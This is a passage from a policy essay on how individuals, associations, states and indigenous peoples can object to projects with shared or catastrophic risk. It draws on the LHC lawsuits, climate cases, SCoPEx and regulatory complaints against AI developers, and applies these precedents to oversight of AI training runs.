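A test that looks only at each person's own risk cannot distinguish between deaths that are spread out and deaths that happen all at once. People disagree about whether the shared risk is worse. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, point out that a family of four may sensibly choose to fly on one plane, so that nobody is left to grieve, while the US president and vice-president fly separately. They also list 19 survey results on whether people would rather have deaths spread out or risk having them all at once, and in 13 of them people were more willing to risk the catastrophe.

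Those surveys were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 lives, so they are weak evidence about human extinction. Rheinberger and Treich also quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that losing 200 million Americans would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. This argument is stronger for extinction, which would also prevent every future life. Even someone who counts only expected deaths has no reason to treat the shared risk as the smaller one. Francis would eliminate a one-in-10,000 chance that all eight million New Yorkers die rather than save 100 Texans from certain death.

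If each person's risk is independent, the first deaths serve as a warning, and the developer can withdraw the model. The pooled compensation funds that Tran examines could pay the victims' families. If the risk is shared, objections are useful only before the harm occurs, and a good safety record proves very little. Even if every training run carried a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, there would be a 99.9% chance of no extinction after 1,000 runs.

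### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

Judges have already considered a claim that an experiment might destroy the world. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider to smash protons together. In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop it. They argued that a collision might turn the Earth into a lump of "strange" matter, create a black hole that would swallow it, or start a runaway reaction with a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle.

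CERN answered that the Earth had already survived far more collisions at these energies than the Large Hadron Collider would produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that cosmic rays with at least the collider's energy had struck the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times, roughly a hundred thousand times the number of collisions planned for the collider.

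The comparison with cosmic rays is incomplete, because a new particle made by a cosmic ray would tend to fly through the Earth, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues replied that dense stars would stop even fast black holes, and those stars have survived too. They concluded that there was no basis for any conceivable threat.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) recounts how the safety argument for CERN's collider changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, other physicists showed that under certain assumptions CERN's could. CERN's next review, in 2003, said that any black hole would evaporate at once, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned that claim. The argument from dense stars followed in 2008.

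Johnson thinks this pattern could mean that the reviewers were working towards a fixed result, and Ellis later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". A kinder reading is that CERN added an argument that did not depend on the disputed theory. The reviewers were not independent, though. Johnson says all five came from CERN's theory division, while the review lists four there and one at a Moscow institute.

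Even excellent reviewers make mistakes. In 2007 a magnet for the collider failed in a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and four engineering reviews had missed it too. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) shows how to include the chance of such a mistake in an estimate of risk:

P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed).

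Suppose the first product is zero. The paper grants, for the sake of discussion, that only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality contains a serious error. If the argument is flawed, the paper considers it too bold to put the chance of disaster below 0.15% without further support. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about one in seven million, or 1,200 expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

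The 0.15% figure is close to a guess, and CERN had several separate arguments, so a flaw in one would not have undermined the others. But the calculation shows that a reviewer's estimate of a one-in-a-billion risk mostly reflects confidence in their own work.

The American judges considered none of this. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case because the law on environmental reviews covers only "major Federal actions". The United States had paid $531 million, less than 10% of the collider's cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. She acknowledged that scientists disagreed about the collider but wrote that policy disagreements belonged in the political process.

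Wagner appealed and lost on standing. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three Ninth Circuit judges held that a "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. They added that an order against the US government would not have stopped CERN, which was never properly served with the lawsuit. The first point would also apply to AI, but an American AI developer could not rely on the second, because an American court can order it to stop.

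Two other attempts failed in Europe. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes one, a request to the European Court of Human Rights for an emergency halt. In the other, a German woman living in Zurich wanted Germany, a member of CERN, to press for less energetic collisions. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), turned her down, but its reasoning is much more useful to future objectors than that of the American courts.

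The German judges did not count it against the woman that everyone else faced the same danger. They held that the graver the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state must act, and that science must have practically ruled out a disaster of apocalyptic scale. The government must gather and weigh the evidence, and a court checks only whether it did so responsibly. The person objecting must explain coherently how the disaster could happen. The woman had not done this, according to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). Even the few scientists who shared her fear claimed only that nobody had disproved it.

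Someone objecting to an AI training run could probably do better under the German test. AI developers have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence, and METR's reviewers said Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence. But the German duty binds only the German state, which has little power over a training run in Texas.

### How far has climate law loosened the rule?

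Climate change also harms everyone, and for two decades courts have been deciding who may sue over it. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the US Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The state owned coastal land that it was losing to rising seas. The majority held that an injury can count even if many others share it, and that the state only had to show that regulation would reduce the risk, not remove it.

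The Supreme Court decided Massachusetts v. EPA (2007) by five votes to four, and the majority gave Massachusetts special consideration because it was a state. In 2023, three justices questioned whether that consideration still had any force. A state may therefore not be able to sue over a risk from AI that has not yet harmed it.

Individuals have done badly in US climate lawsuits. In 2020 a federal appeals court ordered the dismissal of *Juliana v. United States*, which young people had brought in 2015. The court accepted that climate change was injuring them but concluded that it had no power to order the remedy they sought (Crowell & Moring, *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids’ Climate Change Lawsuit Against Federal Government*, 2020). The same court rejected two more youth lawsuits in 2026. In April it found that plaintiffs challenging the use of discounting in cost-benefit analysis met none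 of the three requirements for standing (Adler, *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids Climate Case Against Discounting in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, 2026). In June it dismissed a challenge by 22 young people to three of President Trump's orders (ELR, *Lighthiser v. Trump*, 2026), finding their injuries too speculative to trace to the orders (Law360, *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit*, 2026).

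European judges have been more willing to hear such complaints, but mainly from associations. In a 2024 case before the European Court of Human Rights, four older women and an association with more than 2,000 members complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. None of the four women qualified to complain as individuals, although one had medical certificates showing that heatwaves aggravated her heart condition. ESCR-Net's account of the case, *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, explains that an individual had to show intense exposure to the harm and a pressing need for personal protection.

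The association was allowed to sue, and it won. According to ClientEarth's *Victim or not*, an association must be lawfully established, defend human rights and be qualified to represent the people affected, but those people need not qualify as victims themselves. An association can therefore bring a case that all of its members would lose individually. The judges insisted that this does not let everyone sue on the public's behalf. They also based the rule on the special features of climate change, so an association worried about AI would have to argue for extending it.

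In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that each state owes all others a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, as Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* notes. A state that has suffered no injury can therefore demand that another stop breaking the duty, though it cannot claim compensation for itself. This goes further than the 2001 articles on cross-border harm, under which governments notify the states likely to be affected.

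The judges required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. Mondaq's *ICJ Issues Landmark Opinion on Climate Change* calls this standard flexible enough for harm that builds up from many sources. A government can also be responsible for failing to regulate private companies, according to ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*. But the duty is one of due diligence, so harm alone does not prove a breach.

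The opinion is not binding, and it concerns the environment. If states accepted a similar duty for AI, causation might in some cases be easier to prove than it is for climate change. An escaped model would probably come from one developer, while greenhouse gases come from countless sources. Causation would be harder to prove for lost jobs and the gradual spread of false information, because many developers would each contribute a little, much as emitters do to climate change.

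### Who could speak for everyone?

The simplest alternative to letting eight billion people object is to appoint a public advocate. This official would receive every notice, read the confidential annex, hire experts and file one documented objection on the public's behalf. The advocate would not need to show a personal injury, because the law would give the advocate the right to object.

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can advise public bodies but not overrule them. The first, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, citing its cost and environmental effects. How much her opposition contributed is unclear. Israel's parliament created a similar post in 2001, whose holder could in effect delay a bill by asking for time to study it. Some members resented the interference, and parliament did not replace the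 commissioner when his term ended. An advocate who can delay training runs will provoke similar resentment, so the post should have a fixed term and funding that does not depend on an annual vote.

An advocate could also speak for people who are not yet born, since they cannot receive notice. Foster (2024), in *Due Regard for Future Generations?*, argues that states must already take future people's interests into account when they cause environmental harm. She also notes that the duty to cooperate may not help future people directly, because nobody can cooperate with them.

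Associations are a useful check on an advocate who is timid or too close to the government. They can build expertise over years, and members can share the cost of a case that would be worth $10 to each of them. In the dispute over Meta's training data, a consumer association brought the first German case, while few individual users would have hired a lawyer. But associations represent whoever joins or pays. An AI rule could require them to disclose their funders, so that a developer's competitor could not object through a front group.

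Citizens' assemblies address that weakness by choosing members at random. Ireland gathered 99 citizens and a chair to discuss its ban on abortion, among other subjects. They recommended changing the law, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In France, a climate assembly of 150 people produced 149 proposals in 2020, but the government dropped or weakened many of them. The members later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

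An assembly that needs several months to reach a decision cannot review each training run within a 60-day standstill. Every few years, it could instead answer a more general question on which experts have no special authority, such as how large a risk of catastrophe the public will accept in return for faster medical research. The advocate could then hold developers to the assembly's answer.

An open comment period lets everyone speak, but the number of comments is now almost meaningless. In 2017 the US telecommunications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some websites. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for about 8.5 million of these, and one college student who opposed the repeal submitted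 7.7 million under invented names.

Those campaigns mostly used crude templates, but in 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a health insurance proposal in Idaho. They made up more than half of all the comments submitted. People he tested did no better than chance at identifying them, and today's models write far better than the one he used. Weiss told the officials what he had done and withdrew the comments.

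Officials can solve much of this problem by answering arguments instead of counting comments. If commenters point out a gap in a developer's tests, the developer has to answer once, whether the comments came from 100,000 people or from one person with a chatbot. AI can sort the comments by argument, though a person should check a sample of those it sets aside. This approach gives little weight to people who oppose the training run without a technical reason, as Memphis residents found with air permits. An assembly or an election is a better place for their objections.

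### Don't elected governments already do this?

Judge Gillmor essentially told the collider's critics to take the matter to Congress. Her answer is a serious objection to all of these substitutes. Voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk, but they cannot remove an association, and nobody elected the public advocate. How much danger to accept for how much benefit is a political choice, and a judge who made it for the whole country would take it away from the voters.

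This is a good reason to let elected governments set the limit, but a weaker reason to prevent outsiders from checking whether a developer has stayed within it. The German judges divided the work roughly this way, leaving the government to weigh the evidence but reviewing whether it had done so responsibly. Congress did something similar for air pollution by allowing citizen suits like the one against xAI.

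Voters also need information, because they cannot hold a government responsible for approving a dangerous model under a framework it refuses to publish. A training run may be over in 145 days, long before the next election. A government that wants the model for its armed forces also has its own reasons to approve it.

The argument from elections is weakest outside the developer's country. About 96% of the people who would share the risk from an American training run live in other countries, and hardly any of them can vote in the United States. Their governments could object for them, but only if someone told those governments about the run.

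## How can people and groups that no state speaks for take part?

Under the treaties on shared rivers, states notify other states of planned projects, so the people at risk depend on their own government to tell them and to object on their behalf. Some governments would rather do neither, and they can keep the notice secret. Kenya, for example, planned to buy electricity from Ethiopia's dams on the Omo River, so people who fish in Lake Turkana could not count on the Kenyan government to press their case.

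A government's silence can even count against its people. Tignino (2021) points out in *Prior Notification and Water Rights* that the water charter for the Lake Chad basin treats a state's failure to reply to a notification as tacit consent. A village may first learn of a project when construction begins, months after its government consented by not replying.

A company that trains a model has no duties under these treaties, which bind only states. The 2001 articles on cross-border harm make governments responsible for informing the public likely to be affected and finding out its views. Tignino argues that a customary duty to inform and consult local communities is emerging. Her evidence consists largely of regional treaties in Europe and Latin America and a ruling on indigenous rights, so it would be hard to claim that the duty is already established.

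### Suing and commenting across a border

The simplest remedy is to let foreigners bring court cases and take part in permit hearings in the country where the project is. The river convention forbids a state to discriminate by nationality, residence or place of injury when people seek compensation or other relief in its courts, unless the states concerned have agreed otherwise. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden went further in a 1974 agreement, which lets a Dane harmed by pollution from a Swedish factory challenge the factory's permit in Sweden on the same terms as a Swede.

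Equal access gives foreigners only the rights to take part that local people already have. When xAI brought in its first turbines near Memphis without permits, even the neighbours had no permit application to comment on, so equal access would not have given foreigners one either.

A judge may also decide that a case should be heard in another country. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, a judge in New York sent the victims' lawsuits to India in 1986, where most of the evidence was. By contrast, the UK Supreme Court in 2019 let about 1,800 Zambian villagers sue the mining group Vedanta in England over pollution from a copper mine. Foreigners suing an American AI developer in the United States could fairly argue that the logs, engineers and chips are all there.

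Two European conventions let foreigners comment before a decision is made. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country that plans a project likely to cause significant harm across a border must notify its neighbours and give their public the same chance to comment as its own. The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives people rights to environmental information, participation and access to justice, whatever their citizenship. Participation must begin "when all options are open", as Tignino quotes it, and officials must later explain how they took the comments into account.

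Members of the public can also complain to the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee, which received about 200 complaints in its first two decades. Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, a member of the German parliament, complained about the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station in England. Britain had concluded that the plant was unlikely to have significant effects abroad and had not notified its neighbours. In 2017 the committee found that Britain had broken the Convention, because people in Germany had no reasonable chance to learn about the plant and take part in the decision. A serious accident could affect them, even if one was very unlikely.

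That reasoning would help anyone who fears a rare but enormous AI accident, but the outcome of the case would be much less useful to them, because the committee cannot cancel a permit and construction at Hinkley Point continued.

Neither the Espoo Convention nor the Aarhus Convention lists AI training among the activities it covers. Both list large power stations, so people across a border might get to comment on the gas plant that supplies a European data centre, but not on the model. The United States signed Espoo but never ratified it, and has not joined Aarhus.

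### What indigenous peoples can refuse

Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim, known as free, prior and informed consent. It means that a community decides without pressure, before the work begins and with the relevant facts. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) tells states to consult indigenous peoples in good faith to obtain their consent before approving projects that affect their lands. It goes further for relocation and hazardous materials, forbidding states to move people or store such materials on their land without their consent.

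The declaration is not a treaty, but courts draw on it. In a case brought by the Lhaka Honhat communities, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that Argentina had not properly consulted them about a road and a bridge to Paraguay. Tignino describes this as part of the court's recognition of a right to consent, although the passage she quotes refers to consultation. In an earlier case from Suriname, the court did require consent for large projects with a major impact on a people's territory. Whether a community can refuse therefore depends on how badly the project would affect it.

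### Complaints about lenders and companies

The World Bank's Inspection Panel, which opened in 1994, takes complaints from two or more people who believe the Bank has harmed them, or is likely to, by breaking its own policies. Complainants do not need their government's support. One of the first complaints concerned the Arun III dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from the project in 1995 after the Panel examined it.

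The Panel has received well over 150 requests since then and has investigated only a minority of them. It reports to the Bank's board and cannot award compensation. It could consider a request about a public data centre that the Bank helped a government build, but not one about a developer funded by private investors.

People can bring complaints against a company itself under the guidelines for multinational companies issued by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The guidelines cover human rights, labour and the environment. More than 50 governments have set up a National Contact Point to help resolve complaints, according to Australia's contact point (AusNCP, 2025). People from any country can bring a case, as the OECD's *2025 Annual Report on NCP Activity* (2026) explains, so a fisherman in Bangladesh could complain to the American contact point about a Californian developer.

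The contact point first decides whether the complaint deserves a closer look. The UK National Contact Point's *Initial assessment* (2026) of a charity's complaint against British Airways stresses that this step does not determine whether the company broke the guidelines. The contact point can then offer mediation and publish recommendations, but the guidelines are not binding. In 2025 the contact points brought more companies to mediation than in previous years, though a smaller share of the talks ended in agreement.

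FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, describes two practices that would seriously disadvantage someone objecting to a training run. Some contact points reject complaints about harm that a company's plans might cause. Some drop a case when the company refuses to mediate, which in effect gives the company a veto.

The nearest published precedent for an AI developer involves Facebook. In December 2021 campaigners complained to the Irish contact point that Facebook had enabled the military and others to incite violence in Myanmar in 2017. According to OECD Watch, a network of groups that follows these cases, the complainants hoped for a settlement that would help Rohingya refugee children get an education without waiting for a long lawsuit. Ireland transferred the complaint in June 2022, and the American contact point took the lead. OECD's *An NGO & a social media company*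 still listed the case as in progress in November 2024, almost three years after the complaint, which is far longer than a training run lasts.

### SCoPEx: the balloon that did not fly

An objection with no legal force can achieve more than any of these procedures. In 2014 researchers at Harvard University proposed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) to study solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. A balloon would release a few kilograms of calcium carbonate about 20 kilometres up, and instruments would measure how the particles behaved. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) notes that this is less material than an ordinary plane flight releases.

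Harvard appointed an outside committee, which included Talati, in 2019 to advise on whether and how the SCoPEx experiment should proceed. This was late, since the researchers had been designing the experiment for years and had originally expected to fly it in the United States.

They then planned a test flight for June 2021 from Kiruna, in northern Sweden. The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation would launch the balloon, which would carry no particles. The Keutsch Group, the laboratory of SCoPEx's lead scientist, Frank Keutsch, wanted to check the propellers, winch and navigation. It had looked at American operators, but none could offer a suitable launch that summer because of the pandemic and other problems. The team promised not to fly unless the committee formally recommended it, and asked for a decision by 15 February.

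Kiruna is in the homeland of the Saami, an indigenous people of northern Europe. Nobody from the project consulted them. *Dimming the midnight sun* (2023), a study of the dispute, reports that the Saami heard about the flight from the Indigenous Environmental Network, which campaigns against geoengineering.

On 24 February the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in four countries, wrote to the committee together with three Swedish environmental groups. In their letter, *SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation in Kiruna* (2021), they complained that nobody from the project had talked to the Saami, the Swedish government or Swedish researchers, and that nobody on the committee represented Sweden. They feared that the technology the flight would help to develop might disrupt the weather and weaken efforts to cut emissions, but they did not argue that the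 balloon itself would hurt anyone.

About five weeks later, the Swedish Space Corporation announced that it would not conduct the test flight. AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) reports that the committee had also recommended that the researchers first engage with people in Sweden. The research team said it fully supported the suspension.

No court or regulator had ordered the flight stopped. The letter worked because its recipients could stop the flight, cared what Swedes thought of them, and had little to lose by stopping. The Swedish state owned the launch company, and Harvard's team had made a public promise that limited its own choices. A developer with 100,000 rented chips and no such promise would be much harder to persuade by letter.

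The Saami Council, supported by more than 30 indigenous organisations, then asked Harvard to end the whole project. David Keith, one of the project's leaders, called the Swedish decision "a setback" and said the test might move to the United States, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021), but it never did. Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the committee for a time, acknowledges in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that the public engagement the committee had called for never took place. The researchers suspended work in August 2023, and Keutsch gave up the experiment in March 2024, as Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx* announced for Harvard.

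The letter clearly helped to stop the flight, but its role in ending the project three years later is less clear. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributes the shutdown to opposition from environmentalists and indigenous people, but also quotes Keutsch as saying that it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues". Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination*, attributes it to disagreements over how to govern the research.

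### What critics said was lost

The SCoPEx experiment would have produced measurements to improve the models that scientists use to predict the effects of geoengineering. In Northeastern University's *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*, the climate scientist Ken Caldeira called stopping a harmless experiment "a very dangerous precedent". He feared that a government might one day use the technology in haste without understanding it. In the same piece, Jessica Hellman of the University of Minnesota said research might show that geoengineering is harder than people thought, which would give them a reason not to do it.

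The objectors did not accept that a harmless balloon made the experiment harmless. The Indigenous Environmental Network saw a pattern of researchers testing these technologies on indigenous territories. It also said the project's defenders were wrong to think that indigenous peoples worried only about weaker climate policy.

The loss of openness is more worrying. Bedsworth quotes one of SCoPEx's lead investigators as saying that, if they did it again, "we won't be open in the same way". Gernot Wagner, who used to run Harvard's geoengineering programme, told Temple that responsible researchers who give up leave "ample room for irresponsible actors" (*Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*). Talati gives the example of Stardust Solutions, a company that has raised $60 million to develop reflective particles and, she says, works outdoors without outside oversight.

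But secrecy is also risky. In Alameda, California, researchers began spraying sea salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier in 2024 before local officials and residents understood the full scope of the experiment. The city council stopped it, although independent studies found no harm to health or the environment.

Talati, who has an obvious interest in defending the committee, says that people on both sides cite SCoPEx as proof that oversight cannot work for small experiments. I think the case shows only that objections without legal force mostly restrain developers that announce their plans and care about their reputation. Requiring notice from every developer would at least stop penalising those that are open about their plans.

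### Who could complain about a foreign AI developer?

Suppose an American company plans to train a speech model on recordings of a Saami language that it has collected from the web. The speakers and the Saami Council object, but no government takes up their case.

| Where they could complain | Could they use it? | Before training starts? | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US court | Yes, if they can show an injury of their own | In principle | A binding order |
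| Aarhus compliance committee | No; the United States is not a party | – | – |
| World Bank Inspection Panel | Only if the Bank finances the project | Yes | A report to the Bank's board |
| OECD contact point | Yes | Some reject complaints about future harm | Mediation or recommendations |
| UN human rights experts | Yes | Yes | A public letter to the company |
| A data protection authority in Europe | The speakers could, if European law covers the company | Yes, if they know about the plan | A binding order |

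The UN declaration on indigenous rights supports the Saami in this example, because it says that indigenous peoples have the right to control their cultural heritage. But the declaration addresses states, so the Saami Council can cite it but has no direct way to enforce it against the company.

Canadian privacy regulators have already changed how a foreign developer, OpenAI, trains its models. On 6 May 2026, four of them published the results of an investigation into the company. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) sets out their conclusion that OpenAI had broken Canadian privacy laws when it first trained ChatGPT. OpenAI disputed this but agreed to significantly limit the personal information used to train new models, according to MLex's *OpenAI reaches deal with Canadian regulators to limit private data* (2026).

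The investigation had begun in 2023, far too late to affect the original training, but it still influenced later runs. Complaints can have this effect when a company trains one model after another. Canada's many ChatGPT users also gave its regulators more bargaining power than those of a small, poor country would have had. According to apd.cat, even Canada's federal privacy commissioner said after the case that the country needed stronger enforcement, including the power to issue binding orders.

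On 3 December 2026 the environmental law group ClientEarth and the research group Leitmotiv brought the first climate complaint against OpenAI to independent experts who work for the UN Human Rights Council. They estimate that OpenAI's activity could add about 116 million tons of carbon dioxide between 2026 and 2030. The estimate assumes that OpenAI's computing capacity will grow from 10 to 30 gigawatts over that period (Infobae, *Dos organizaciones denunciaron a OpenAI ante la ONU por las emisiones*, 2026).

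The groups compare that total with the combined annual emissions of Norway and Ireland. This is a little misleading, because the total covers five years of OpenAI's emissions while the figure for the two countries covers only one. OpenAI's average would be about 23 million tons a year, which is still a great deal for one company.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces human rights complaint over climate emissions* reports that OpenAI replied that it works with partners who prioritise clean energy. The experts could write to the company asking for an explanation, but their guidance would not be binding. In *Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue*, Nowak and van Veen (2026), two of the complainants, describe the UN's principles on business and human rights as binding on companies. That overstates the principles' legal force, since they are not a treaty.

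A letter can still have an effect after it is sent. A similar complaint by ClientEarth led UN experts to issue a warning in 2023 about the oil company Aramco and its financiers, and the warning later came up in a lawsuit against the Dutch bank ING. California is due to publish large companies' emissions reports in early February 2027, which should give the experts better evidence than an outside estimate.

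### Who gave them a mandate?

Anyone can found a group and claim to speak for a people. The Saami Council is an association of organisations, and Sweden also has an elected Saami Parliament. In Haida Gwaii, off the coast of British Columbia, a Haida band council approved an experiment that fertilised the ocean. *Dimming the midnight sun* notes that this council was one of two on the islands, and that many Haida people thought it did not express the majority's opinion.

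A group's mandate matters much less when it objects than when it consents. If a group shows that a model can break into a clinic's records, the developer has to fix the problem no matter who found it. But a group that consents or signs a settlement is deciding for other people, so it should have to show that those people chose it to represent them. The Inter-American Court requires states to consult indigenous peoples through their representative institutions. This is a sensible safeguard because it stops a developer from picking whichever council is most likely to agree.

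In its letter, the Saami Council made the same complaint about Harvard's committee. Harvard had chosen the committee itself, and almost all its members were American citizens or residents. AI developers are also unelected, so if a company dismisses its critics as unrepresentative, they can say the same about it.

### When consent becomes a veto

The letter also said that research on this kind of geoengineering must not advance without "full, global consensus on its acceptability". Under that rule, one government or one determined group could stop the research for everyone. The same rule for AI would amount to a permanent ban on training, since there is no prospect of worldwide agreement.

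Consent over a community's own territory is much narrower, and communities do sometimes give it. Australian researchers got consent from the Manduburra, the area's traditional owners, for a cloud-brightening experiment near the Great Barrier Reef, and a Manduburra observer took part. If the Manduburra had refused, the researchers could have looked for another site. Landowners have much the same power when they refuse to sell, and few people consider that a veto over construction.

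Indigenous groups also have practical reasons to refuse early. According to *Dimming the midnight sun*, consultation has often meant telling them what others had already decided, and they have learned that their best chance is to say no before anyone has spent much money. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) argues that communities should help to set the aims and limits of AI systems, and warns against "participation-washing", which means inviting people to take part but giving them no influence. A developer that gave reasons when it answered objections, and let an outside expert check the answers, would give a wary community less cause to refuse at once.

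For AI, it would make sense to require a community's consent for a data centre on its land or for the use of recordings that it holds. The community would have to support any other objection with reasons and evidence, as anyone else would. A Saami archive could then keep its recordings out of a company's speech model, but it could not stop the company from training the model on Finnish.
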